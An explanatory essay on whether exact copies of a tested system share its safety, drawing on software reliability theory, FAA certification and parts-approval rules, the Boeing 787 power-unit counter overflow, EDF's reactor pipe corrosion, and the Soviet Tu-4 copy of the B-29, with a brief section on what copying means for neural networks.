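# Does an exact copy of a tested system keep the original's safety?

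## What a test of one system says about its copy

Safety engineers rarely test every unit of a product they approve. An aircraft maker flight-tests a few planes of a new type and then delivers hundreds. A software company tests one build of a program and ships it to every customer, and an AI developer evaluates one trained model before running it on thousands of machines. In each case, people treat the copies as safe because the original passed. Much of the theory about when this is justified comes from reliability engineering, the study of how often systems fail, especially work on safety-critical software in the 1990s. Software is a useful starting point because anyone can copy a program exactly, which rules out copying errors and makes the other difficulties easier to see.

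Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The original passed its tests under stated conditions.
2. The copy matches the original in everything that affects safety.
3. The copy will work under the same conditions.
4. Therefore the copy is as safe as the original.

If the copy is exact and runs under the same conditions, only chance can make it behave differently from the original, so it is as safe as the original. This doesn't show that the original was safe, since an exact copy of a dangerous system is also dangerous. The reason for thinking the original was safe is the tests.

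The premise about the tests is weakest when the failure that matters is too rare to show up in any practical trial. The premise about matching is doubtful when nobody has a full list of what affects safety, as can happen with materials, factory processes and neural networks retrained from scratch. The premise about conditions fails most easily for things that can be copied most exactly, such as software. An engineer can move an unchanged program to a new machine in an afternoon, and inspecting the program won't reveal the move.

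### Random and systematic failure

Here, a *design* is the full specification that many units can share, and an *item* is one physical unit or running installation that follows it. Items fail in two ways. A *random failure* comes from wear or a chance defect in one item. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) lists corrosion and wear-out as typical causes. A *systematic failure* comes from the design, so every faithful copy can fail the same way.

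Software has only systematic faults. Littlewood (1996) calls it "pure design" in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*. It has no parts that age, so its failures come from human mistakes. The faults are present from the first day of service until someone removes them. Hardware has design faults too, and Littlewood adds that they have come to matter more as engineers have got better at guarding against broken components.

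Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that calling software failures "systematic" describes only their mechanism, not whether they are predictable. If a program fails on some input, it will fail again whenever exactly the same circumstances return. But nobody knows when they will return, so a faulty program's failures are as irregular as those of a worn bearing, and engineers need probabilities for both.

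This distinction determines how much copying can improve safety. Adding a second pump reduces the risk from random failure, because the two are unlikely to wear out in the same hour. But a second copy of a faulty program has the same fault, so both copies fail together when given the same inputs. In practice, the inputs are seldom exactly the same. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. This arrangement tolerated 82 per cent of the failures caused by software, because many of them occurred only in particular internal states that the two machines did not share. In an experiment they also cite, Ammann and Knight retried failed programs on slightly altered inputs, and the retry failed between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault.

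A test of one item therefore gives direct evidence about the design it shares with its copies, but only indirect evidence about a copy's own welds and bearings, through whatever it shows about the factory's workmanship.

### The failure set and the conditions of use

Littlewood and colleagues give a simple model of systematic failure. Imagine a list of every situation x that a system could meet. For the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, one situation would be a whole history of temperatures, pressures and flow rates, since the program's response depends on what came before as well as on the latest reading. The design handles some of these situations correctly and fails in others. The ones in which it fails make up its *failure set*, F. Now let Q(x) be the share of uses that present situation x. The probability that a use picked at random ends in failure is

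p = Σ Q(x), summed over all x in F.

An exact copy has the same F as the original because F is a property of the design. Copying does not reproduce Q, which is a property of the place where the system works. Q and the list of situations together make up the *conditions of use*.

Suppose a controller fails in exactly one situation, a particular sequence of sensor readings, and at the plant where it passed its trials that sequence turns up in one use in a million. Then p is 0.000001, and at 10,000 uses a year the plant can expect one failure a century. A second plant installs a perfect copy. The fatal sequence is the same, but this plant starts and stops more often, and here the sequence turns up in one use in a thousand. Now p is 0.001. The second plant can expect ten failures a year from a controller that no inspection could tell apart from the first. Nor would the trials have given much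 warning: 10,000 trial uses at the original plant had a 99 per cent chance of passing without a single failure. (A calmer plant would have made the same controller safer than the original, for the same reason.)

In practice nobody can do this calculation, because, as Littlewood observed in 1996, an engineer doesn't know which inputs will cause failure or which inputs will arrive. Not knowing which inputs will arrive wouldn't matter if F were empty, since p would then be zero whatever Q was, and the copy could be used anywhere within the range of situations on the list. Testing cannot establish that F is empty for a complex program. Mathematical proof looks more promising, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may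 be wrong about either.

Peter Ladkin's essay *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013) works through an invented but realistic case. A supplier has sold a hundred temperature sensors, all running the same version of their software, which have logged over half a million hours of service without a dangerous failure. The sensors normally operate at about 100°C. Occasionally something goes wrong at a plant and the temperature spikes to 500°C. The operators then shut the plant down, and the sensor's software restarts. A new customer's process reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification covers these temperatures, and the supplier leaves the software unchanged. However, the supplier has to use newer peripheral chips, which, according to thorough documentation, carry out every instruction exactly as the old ones did.

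The new chips raise error signals more often in the heat, sometimes four at once. The memory for logging them has room for only two such bursts, so the third overflows it and the software stops. At the old plants, the restart had always cleared the memory before this happened. The sensor now fails about once a fortnight. Its safety rating allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so it is failing roughly 300 times too often. Two premises no longer hold. The new chips matched the old ones in the property that everybody checked, but differed in heat tolerance, which nobody had listed as relevant. The overflow must also have been in the failure set all along, but the situation that causes it used to arise practically never and now arises every couple of weeks.

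The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* says a supplier cannot accept slightly different conditions in return for slightly less confidence, because software has many points where a small change of input produces a completely different response. Under the formula, however, moving some share of all uses into fatal situations raises p by at most that share. Moving one use in a thousand therefore matters little for a system that may fail one time in ten, but it could make a system that may fail one time in a million about a thousand times as likely to fail. So the chapter's answer is close to right for the systems whose safety people worry about most.

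### How little a clean record proves

Even with the conditions held fixed, a run of tests without failure supports less than it seems to. Suppose failures come at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−rn). A tester who wants confidence c that the true rate is below r has to run the system until that chance has dropped to 1 − c, so that a system as bad as r would probably have failed by now. Solving for n gives

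n = −ln(1 − c) / r.

For a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, n is about 300,000 hours (34 years of continuous running) at 95 per cent confidence and 460,000 hours (53 years) at 99 per cent. Ladkin gives these figures for 90 and 95 per cent, which is too strict; by the formula, 90 per cent takes only 230,000 hours. The same arithmetic works for systems that act only on demand. Littlewood and colleagues give about 4,600 demands without failure for 99 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand will fail, and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. They report that the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain was tested this way.

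Copies of a system fail in the same situations, so hours of testing on different copies can be added together. A hundred copies can collect 460,000 hours in a little over six months. But each copy must meet its own fresh sample of situations, because a hundred copies running in step on the same inputs provide no more evidence than one.

The hours count only under conditions that Ladkin sets out. The recorded inputs must follow the same distribution as future inputs. Somebody must have noticed every failure, which can be difficult. In his example, the component that failed was the logger, so it could not record its own crash. The software must also have stayed the same throughout. Repairing a fault may introduce a new one, so Littlewood and colleagues recommend conservatively treating the repaired version as a new program with no failure-free hours. By that standard, the original's hours don't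 count for a copy with even one small correction.

All this is manageable for a rate of one in 100,000 hours, but aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than one in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is reasonable because, across a fleet of a thousand aircraft in service for thirty years, such a rate still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. The requirement is so strict partly because there are so many copies.

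In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one unit on test, 114,155 years with ten units, and 114 years with ten thousand. Even then, a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

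They also looked for ways around the problem. One was to record how a program's failure rate drops as testers find and remove its faults, and to project the trend forward. In a program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Another was to test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, this cuts the expected test time to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so its testing can hardly be sped up.

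Littlewood and Strigini approached the limit through Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours must already have watched a billion. Starting with more confidence in the system would shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on that confidence. In one of their examples, the target is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts a thousand hours, so the observer more or less has to believe in the million before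 the test begins.

Looking back on their 1993 work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by its main message but corrected a misreading. Others had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that tests can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. Cheap computing had since made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough simulated hours, the amount of testing is no longer the obstacle, and the remaining doubts are whether the simulator is faithful and whether the *oracle*, the means of telling a right output from a wrong one, can be trusted. The 1993 arithmetic is still sound, but its figures don't apply to every system.

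Testing the original justifies, at most, the same confidence in a copy. If 300,000 hours without a failure support a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, they support the same claim about an exact copy in the same conditions. They don't support a rate of one in a billion, however exact the copy is.

### What there is to copy in a learned system

There are several things one could copy from a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, whereas with an ordinary program the choice is obvious. A network's *architecture* is the arrangement of its computing units and the connections between them. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs through a large body of examples, the *training data*, and adjusts the weights a little at a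 time to reduce the network's errors. The *training recipe* is the procedure for doing this, which specifies the architecture, the kind of data, the size of each adjustment, and when to stop. The starting values, and usually the order of the examples, are random, and the *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices so that someone else can repeat them.

People may call any of the following a copy of the same model.

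| What someone copies | What the copy shares with the original | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture | The arrangement of units and connections | All of the weights, and so almost everything the network has learned |
| The training recipe | The architecture and the training procedure | The particular examples, the random choices and the resulting weights |
| The recipe with the same data and seed | Everything that the developer deliberately put into training | Ideally nothing; in practice, rounding differences between processors or software versions can grow into different weights |
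| The outputs, by training a new model on the original's answers (*distillation*) | Roughly, the answers to the questions that someone put to the original | The weights, often the architecture, and the answers to other questions |
| The weights | The whole of what the network learned | The software that runs it, the filters and access rules around it, and the conditions of use |

Where a learned system fails depends on its weights. A copy with the same weights fails in the same places, provided the surrounding software does the same calculations with them. The main remaining worry is the conditions of use, as with an ordinary program. Other kinds of copying guarantee the same failures only if they happen to arrive at the same weights. Otherwise they produce a new design, which may pass every test the original passed and still fail in different places, a problem researchers call underspecification.

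Someone who trains a new system from the same recipe is trusting that a process that produced a safe system before will do so again. Littlewood and Strigini examined that argument in 1993, with human software teams in mind. If each use of a method is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and we start with no opinion about that chance, then after n successes in n trials the probability that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten good systems out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next will fall short. After a single good system, the chance is one in three. A developer can gather more trials than a software house by running the same recipe hundreds of times, at least for small networks. But each run counts as a success only after someone has shown that the network it produced is safe enough, and for rare failures that means repeating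 the long test for every network.

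## Airliners and reactors built to one approved design

US law uses three certificates to extend the tests of a few aircraft to a whole fleet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them under federal regulations (14 CFR Part 21). A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate approves a factory's system for building to that design, and an airworthiness certificate clears one aircraft to fly. The French utility EDF similarly built its nuclear reactors in series of near-identical units. In both industries, an approved design has turned out to contain an undetected fault, which the copies shared.

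### From the design to the individual aircraft

To get a type certificate, the maker has to show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards. Some of this testing leaves the aircraft unusable. For example, engineers typically load a full-size airframe to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and that airframe never carries passengers.

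Section 21.35 requires at least 300 hours of reliability flights if the engines are turbines of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. Flying 300 hours without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a hundred hours. That limit is far higher than one in a billion hours, so most of the case for the design has to come from analysis of how strong the parts are, which systems back each other up and how failures could combine.

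The type certificate also includes operating limitations, such as maximum speeds and weights. The FAA therefore approves the design only for stated conditions of use, and pilots have to stay within them.

The production certificate addresses whether the copies match. Under the *Quality system* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the maker must document a system that ensures each product conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The system includes procedures for controlling suppliers and for making sure that workers use only current, approved drawings. The factory must also fly each aircraft it builds to check for faults in that aircraft, such as a badly rigged control or a faulty pump. Nobody expects this flight to reveal much about the design. A record attached to the certificate lists every model that the factory may build (Code of Federal Regulations,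 2013).

After that, each aircraft needs little further proof. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the current online text of the rules, entitles the owner of a new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate to an airworthiness certificate "without further showing", though the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. If the maker holds a type certificate but no production certificate, it must supply a signed statement of conformity, and the FAA must inspect the aircraft before issuing the airworthiness certificate. Approval of the factory therefore takes the place of a government inspection of every aircraft. *Standard Airworthiness Certification of New Aircraft* (FAA, 2006) closed a gap in the rules that had let certain new aircraft qualify for a standard certificate even though no approved factory had built them.

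Under the eCFR definition, an airworthiness approval means that the aircraft "conforms to its approved design" and "is in a condition for safe operation". Conformity lets the owner rely on everything the maker showed about the design, including how well it avoids systematic failure. The requirement for safe condition concerns random failure, and an aircraft can stop meeting it. For that reason, a standard certificate stays in force only while the owner has the aircraft maintained according to the rules, and a buyer who needs a new certificate for a used aircraft must have the aircraft inspected again.

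### Another company's copy of an approved part

An airline that needs a new turbine blade can buy one from a company other than the engine's maker, if that company has a parts manufacturer approval, or PMA. To get this approval under section 21.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must submit test reports and computations showing that its design meets the airworthiness standards, unless it shows that the design is identical to one already covered by a type certificate.

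The second route, which the FAA calls *identicality*, writes the inference from original to copy into law. The FAA's guidance page *Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA)* says that the part must be "the same in all respects" as the approved design. A licence from the original maker is enough to show this. A company without a licence has to prove it, and the FAA's advisory circular 21.303-4, *Application For Parts Manufacturer Approval Via Tests And Computations Or Identicality* (2014), says that "every respect" includes dimensions, tolerances and processes. A tolerance is the amount by which a dimension may vary from its nominal value. Two parts with the same measurements can therefore come from different designs if one drawing permits more variation than the other or if one maker hardens the steel differently.

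Very few outside manufacturers can prove that their design for a part is identical to the approved one. According to the FAA's instructions to its staff, *Part Manufacturer Approval Procedures* (2023), a finding of identicality is typically possible only if the applicant has the original drawing and the production specifications it refers to. Staff may disregard cosmetic attributes such as colour. They must reject any identicality application that relies solely on reverse engineering (working out a design from finished parts), because this "will not normally produce an identical design".

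Even the original drawing may not contain everything needed to copy a part. The FAA tells staff to look for notes on the drawing that, for example, require parts to match samples the original maker's engineers approved, or require approval of every source from raw stock to finished part. Some of the specification is then in the samples or a list of suppliers, and an applicant who can't supply that information has to use tests and computations instead.

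The FAA requires more than proof of identicality for the most dangerous parts, which are critical parts and life-limited parts (those that mechanics must replace after a fixed period of use). Under the FAA circular, an applicant who claims that such a part is identical must show that its manufacturing processes, inspections and test procedures produce an identical part. The applicant must also submit test results showing the same attributes and life limits as the original. These results are redundant in principle, since an identical part would last as long as the original, but they help check whether the list of things to match was complete.

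### Why measuring the original is not enough

Most manufacturers that copy a part without its drawings therefore use tests and computations. The FAA distinguishes general analysis, which shows directly that the part meets each regulation, from comparative analysis, which shows that the part is at least equal to the original. Most applicants combine the two. For a turbine blade, they might compare how the original and the copy vibrate. The FAA's *Comparative Endurance Test Method to Show Durability for Parts Manufacturer Approval* (2009) describes a side-by-side endurance test that applicants can use if they cannot otherwise show that an engine part is as durable as the original.

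The copier usually begins by buying at least three new originals with traceable paperwork, from separate production runs if possible, and measuring them. Under the FAA circular, the copy's dimensions may vary no more than those of the sampled originals, unless the copier justifies a wider range by analysis, fit checks or tests.

Materials take more work. A laboratory has to cut up originals to find

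- the composition of each material;
- its properties, such as strength, hardness, grain size and resistance to fatigue;
- its form, for example whether the maker cast or forged it;
- any special process, such as heat treatment or shot peening (bombarding the surface with small beads to strengthen it).

A ruler or laser scanner detects almost none of this. Two blades of the same shape can have very different fatigue lives because one has a coarser grain. The applicant must sometimes also consider how a part affects the parts around it. A slightly heavier compressor blade may work well but shorten the life of the disc that holds it. Unlike identicality, this route lets the applicant use a different material if its properties are at least as good. Some simple, non-critical parts need only dimensional and material analysis, with little or no testing.

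Copying a part's shape by measuring it can also introduce errors. The FAA's *Geometry and Dimensional Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis*, published in September 2025, describes how copiers of turbine engine parts introduce differences by accident, for example by combining tolerances wrongly. Suppose the original drawing allows a surface to lie up to 0.10 mm either side of its nominal position, and allows its profile to vary by up to 0.03 mm within that band. A copier who measures the two variations separately and adds them would allow 0.13 mm, 30 per cent more than the original design permits.

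Another problem is the choice of datum, the point or surface from which engineers measure the rest of a part. The original maker chose datums to suit how the part works in the engine, but the copier may not know what they were. If the copier compares the two parts using different datums, the original can look more variable than it is and the copy less variable, which biases the comparison in the copy's favour.

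Such differences can be dangerous. In a turbine, a blade's root, or dovetail, slots into a matching groove in the disc. The FAA explains that more variation in the dovetail can increase stress where the two touch, until the blade or the disc breaks. It also reports that some reverse-engineered parts had unintended differences that affected other parts of the engine and went undetected until their effects appeared in service. Like the hot temperature sensors in Ladkin's example, these parts matched the originals in the properties people had checked but differed in others that mattered.

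### How many parts to compare

Applicants often support a comparison with statistics, and the FAA thinks many have used the wrong test. Its draft circular for engine parts, *Sample Size Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis*, describes applicants who measure a few originals and a few copies and compare the averages with a t-test. This test assumes that the two groups are the same unless the data show otherwise, so when no difference is detected, the applicant concludes that the parts are equivalent. But with only a few parts, the test would probably have missed a difference even if there was one. In an earlier circular, *Statistical Analysis Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis Based Compliance Findings* (2014), the FAA calculated that with nine parts from each maker and the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the averages must differ by 1.7 standard deviations for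 the test to detect the difference 95 per cent of the time.

The more rigorous method starts from the opposite assumption, that the parts differ by more than an allowed amount d, and asks for evidence that they don't. If measurements of each kind of part have standard deviation s, the draft gives the number needed from each maker as

N = 2s²(z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here z₁ depends on the risk the applicant will accept of finding a difference between two identical populations, and z₂ on the accepted risk of missing a real difference of d. The FAA's example allows 20 per cent for the first risk (z₁ = 1.28) and 5 per cent for the second (z₂ = 1.64). With s = 8 and d = 5, N is 44, so the applicant needs 88 parts in all. Halving the allowed difference would quadruple N to 176. The formula doesn't determine d, and choosing it requires knowing how large a difference the engine can tolerate.

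Because few applicants can buy so many engine parts, the draft also offers what it calls a practical approach, which requires at least 30 original parts from at least three production lots. The FAA says passing this test shows only that there is no reason to reject the assumption that the averages are equal.

Makers of replacement parts objected to the draft. Their trade body, the Modification and Replacement Parts Association, argued in *FAA Issues Draft “Sample Size” Advisory Circular that Would Apply to PMA* (2025) that the draft implied every comparative application needed statistics, and that this is typically incorrect for features that people can measure directly. The repair stations' association, ARSA, reported in *Preventing Burdensome AC for PMA Applications* that it and five other groups had filed comments against the draft.

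The objection is partly right. If a hole must be between 9.98 and 10.02 mm wide, a factory can measure the hole in every copy and discard any copy outside the limits, so it doesn't need to infer anything from a sample. But a copier without the drawing has to estimate those limits from a sample of originals.

A small sample does less harm here than in the t-test, where it makes a bad copy more likely to pass. If the copier has measured n originals from a stable production process, the chance that the next original falls outside the measured range is 2 / (n + 1). That is one in two after three parts and about one in fifteen after thirty. A copier who stays within the range of three parts therefore keeps to much tighter limits than the original maker did, which is expensive but errs on the side of safety. So the case for large samples is strongest for properties such as fatigue strength, which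 can't be measured on a part that will be sold.

### Faults that the copies inherit

An exact copy of a part reproduces any dangerous flaw in the original. The FAA deals with known flaws through *airworthiness directives*, legally binding orders to inspect, repair, replace or stop using something. Under the FAA circular, an applicant must identify every directive against the original part and show that its own design does not reproduce the unsafe condition. If a directive removes the original from service, FAA staff must reject the copy unless the applicant can show this. They would have to reject an exact copy of such a part because it would have the same unsafe condition.

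Airworthiness directives rely on the same inference as certificates, that evidence about one aircraft is also evidence about its copies, but they apply it to failures instead of passed tests. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026) required inspections on all helicopters of six models after a report that one helicopter had lost its horizontal stabilizer in flight.

The FAA's 2015 directive on the Boeing 787 concerned a fault that had not yet occurred in flight. Each of the 787's two engines drives two generators, and each generator has its own control unit. All four units run the same software, which includes a counter that increases for as long as the unit has power. Boeing found in laboratory tests that the counter overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then enters a failsafe mode and stops supplying electricity. If all four units had started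 up together, they would do this at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft.

The directive does not give the size of the counter, but 248 days fits a very common kind. A computer that stores a whole number in 32 binary digits, one of them for the sign, can count up to 2³¹ − 1. If it adds one every hundredth of a second, it runs out after 2³¹ hundredths of a second, and

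2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) = 248.55 days.

The designers had provided four units so that the aircraft could survive the loss of one or two. This works extremely well against random failures. If each unit had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing on a flight, all four would fail on about one flight in a trillion. But the overflow depends only on time since power-up, so spare units that had started together offered no protection. Similarly, the Ariane 5 rocket's backup guidance unit was no help because it ran the same software as the main one. The 787's counters would have stayed in step, unlike the internal states of Tandem's paired computers. Even starting the units on different days would have helped, since the first shutdown would have given a warning.

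In the failure-set model, 248 days of unbroken power had been in the 787's failure set since the first aircraft. It accounted for almost none of the aircraft's actual use, because airlines normally switch an aircraft off for maintenance long before that. Since 248 days is almost 6,000 hours, neither 300 nor 3,000 hours of reliability flying would have revealed the problem. The FAA first changed the conditions of use, ordering operators to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days while Boeing worked on a software update.

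### The French reactors

An airline can switch off a 787 for a few minutes with very little disruption. A shared fault can be much more disruptive when the remedy is slow, as France found from late 2021. EDF then operated 56 reactors of a few standard designs: 32 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 megawatts in two versions (P4 and P'4), and four of about 1,450 megawatts (N4).

In October 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of the N4 reactor Civaux 1, EDF found signs of cracks near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which floods the reactor core with cooling water in an accident. The ultrasonic inspection was meant to find cracks from repeated heating and cooling, but laboratory examination of pipe sections showed stress corrosion, a form of cracking in metal under tension and in contact with a fluid that attacks it. Engineers had thought this type of stainless steel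 was largely immune to stress corrosion under normal reactor conditions.

EDF shut the other three N4 reactors as a precaution, and soon found the same damage at Penly 1, a P'4. By the spring of 2022 it had twelve reactors out of service to check for the damage or repair it. It concluded that the main cause was the layout of the pipes, which let hot and cooler water settle in layers and stress the metal. The four N4 and twelve P'4 reactors were the most exposed. The older 900-megawatt units and the P4s, whose pipes were laid out differently, were much less affected.

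French nuclear output fell from about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, a drop of 23 per cent and the lowest total since 1988. The causes were stress corrosion, a maintenance backlog from the pandemic, and strikes in the autumn. EDF's forecasts give a rough idea of how much the corrosion contributed. Before discovering it, EDF expected to produce between 330 and 360 terawatt-hours in 2022, but by May it expected between 280 and 300. The midpoint had dropped by 55 terawatt-hours, about two thirds of the eventual fall, and EDF attributed the revisions mainly to the corrosion.

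In early 2023 EDF reported a far deeper crack at Penly 1, extending through 23 mm of a pipe wall 27 mm thick. EDF had not considered that line vulnerable, because its layout did not produce the same stresses. But welders had repaired the joint twice while building the reactor, which had probably left the metal under tension. An engineer could have predicted the first cracks in other reactors from their shared drawings, but needed the construction records of an individual weld to find this one. EDF then had to search the records of its other reactors for repaired welds, including reactors whose pipe layout had raised no concern.

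Output recovered to about 320 terawatt-hours in 2023, 362 in 2024 and roughly 370 in 2025. But in June 2025 EDF reported new signs of the corrosion at Civaux 2, one of the four N4 reactors that had been out of service at the end of 2021.

### Is a standard fleet safer?

Operators still have a reason to use identical machines, because they are easier to repair. Once EDF understood the problem, it could have the same replacement pipe sections made for one P'4 after another, and it decided to replace the vulnerable lines in these reactors without waiting to find cracks in each. A utility with 56 different reactors would have had to design 56 repairs, and it would have learned much less from a crack in one about where to look in the rest. The 787's operators likewise needed only one laboratory discovery and one instruction.

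Suppose a company runs 60 machines of one design, which has a single hidden fault. The fault makes each machine fail once in a hundred years on average, and after the first failure the company needs six months to repair the whole fleet. The first failure comes after about 20 months on average, and the company can expect another 0.3 failures during the repairs, for a total of 1.3. Now suppose it runs three designs, with 20 machines of each, and each design has its own hidden fault that causes failures at the same rate. Each fault now takes five years on average to appear, and the company finds it only after a failure. The company again expects 0.3 failures during repairs, 0.1 for each design, but there are three first failures, so the total is 3.3. If failures come one at a time, the single-design fleet has fewer of them, because the first failure leads to repairs on all 60 machines.

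The comparison changes if the company must stop every machine of a design as soon as it discovers a fault. Both fleets lose 30 machine-years, because 60 machines stand idle for half a year in one and three groups of 20 stand idle for half a year each in the other. But the standard fleet loses all 60 at once. This might be tolerable for an airline that can hire other aircraft. It is a bigger problem for a country that gets most of its electricity from the fleet. In 2013, well before the discovery at Civaux, the French nuclear regulator advised the government to keep enough spare generating capacity to shut several reactors at the same time over a common fault. In 2022 France was also helped by having a fleet that was only partly standard. If all 56 reactors had shared the N4's pipe layout, the discovery at Civaux would have cast doubt on every one.

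The argument for standard fleets also assumes that people have time to learn from the first failure before the next. This is usually true of reactors and aircraft, since two of them rarely meet the same rare situation on the same day. But four identical control units on one aircraft can fail together if they started counting at the same moment, which leaves no time to learn. An airline may therefore have good reason to buy a hundred identical 787s, even though the aircraft's designer has good reason to worry about the four identical control units inside each one.

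## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

FAA staff must reject a claim that a part is identical to the original if the claim rests solely on reverse-engineering finished parts. Between 1945 and 1947 the Soviet Union reverse-engineered a whole aircraft, the Boeing B-29 Superfortress, which was the most advanced heavy bomber of the Second World War. Soviet factories had built 847 of the copies, called the Tupolev Tu-4, by 1952.

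The United States had refused to supply the Soviet Union with B-29s under Lend-Lease, its programme for equipping allies. But in 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. A fourth crashed after its crew bailed out. In June 1945 Stalin cancelled a bomber that Andrei Tupolev's design bureau was developing and ordered the bureau to make an exact copy of the B-29 within two years.

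According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Stalin insisted on an exact copy because he expected one concession to lead to many others. This was sound engineering, since a thicker panel needs longer rivets and adds weight that the landing gear must carry. Boeing's engineers had already worked through these effects for the B-29, and someone who copies the plane exactly can rely on their work without understanding it.

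### One aircraft in pieces

Tupolev's engineers dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special* in a Moscow hangar, kept the *Ding Hao* on the ground as a reference, and flew the third bomber, *Ramp Tramp*, to gather data and train crews. They also salvaged parts from the wreck. They numbered, photographed, measured and weighed each of the dismantled bomber's roughly 105,000 parts and analysed what it was made of. A thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations worked on the project.

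Engineers who measured a hole in the dismantled B-29 learned its size but not its tolerance, which the drawings would have given. A Soviet factory needed the tolerance to decide which parts to scrap. Measuring the same hole in a second B-29 helps only a little, because even if the manufacturing process is stable, the size of the hole in a third will fall outside the range of the first two about two times in three.

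An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare reports that the interned B-29s performed slightly below the American figures in Soviet tests because they had seen a good deal of wear. An engineer measuring a worn bearing has to estimate its size when new. The four aircraft also belonged to three different versions from two factories, and only one had the rubber de-icing boots that the Tu-4 would use. The bureau therefore had to choose which features of which aircraft to copy.

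The engineers had flight and maintenance manuals that the Americans had left on board, as well as photographs and stolen technical material that Soviet intelligence had already collected. *Tu-4 BULL*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, reports a post-war defector's claim that the Soviets had partial sets of B-29 blueprints in 1943. If so, the Tu-4 was not purely reverse-engineered, though with only partial blueprints the engineers would still have had to do most of the measuring.

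### Suppliers, secret police and a patch

Some suppliers wanted to use their own products or manufacturing methods, and a few of their products were better than the American ones. Tupolev required them to match the Boeing sample. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) gives two reasons: a change to one part could force changes to others, and Lavrentiy Beria, whom Stalin had put in charge of enforcing the order, might treat even a harmless change as treason. Tupolev had already spent years as a prisoner on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany. Leonid Kerber, Tupolev's equipment specialist on the project, recalled that engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission to use Soviet parachutes.

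In the best-known story about the Tu-4, the Soviets copied even the repair to a damaged B-29. According to Smithsonian magazine, Tupolev did approve the exact copying of a patch on the fuselage and of the interior paint colours, but rumours that his engineers also reproduced flak damage on the wings are exaggerated. Kerber told the article's author in a 1991 interview that the stories were "partially true". He explained that copying such trivial details protected the team from being accused of ignoring Stalin's order.

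It is reasonable to believe that the bureau copied a patch, but less reasonable to repeat that it copied battle damage. The evidence for the patch is decent but thin. Kerber was there and had no obvious reason to invent it, but he was speaking more than forty years later, and much of what historians know about the project comes from him. The article also seems to place the patch on *Ramp Tramp*, which was not the aircraft the engineers dismantled to measure. A production drawing showing the patch, or a surviving Tu-4 with one, would be much better evidence.

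Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that the engineers copied blindly. According to Kerber, they knew the patch did nothing. They copied details exactly when an inspector could see them and copying them was easy, but made large changes elsewhere.

### Metric sheet and unfamiliar alloys

The B-29's aluminium skin had a standard thickness of 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 mm. Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric thicknesses and couldn't make it, so engineers had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be and decide whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. The Tu-4's skin ended up between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick.

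Rounding to the nearest available thickness would not have been safe. Suppose the choice for a 1.5875 mm panel is between sheets of 1.5 and 1.8 mm. The first is 5.5 per cent thinner, and under tension the panel loses 5.5 per cent of its strength. But a thin flat panel under compression usually buckles long before the metal itself gives way, and the load that buckles it varies with the cube of the thickness. The thinner sheet therefore keeps only

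(1.5 / 1.5875)³ = 0.84

of the original's buckling load, a loss of 16 per cent. The thicker sheet raises the buckling load by 46 per cent but makes the panel 13 per cent heavier. To choose between them, an engineer has to know how the panel carries its load, and a micrometer can't measure that. Boeing's engineers had done those calculations, and the Soviet engineers had to do them again.
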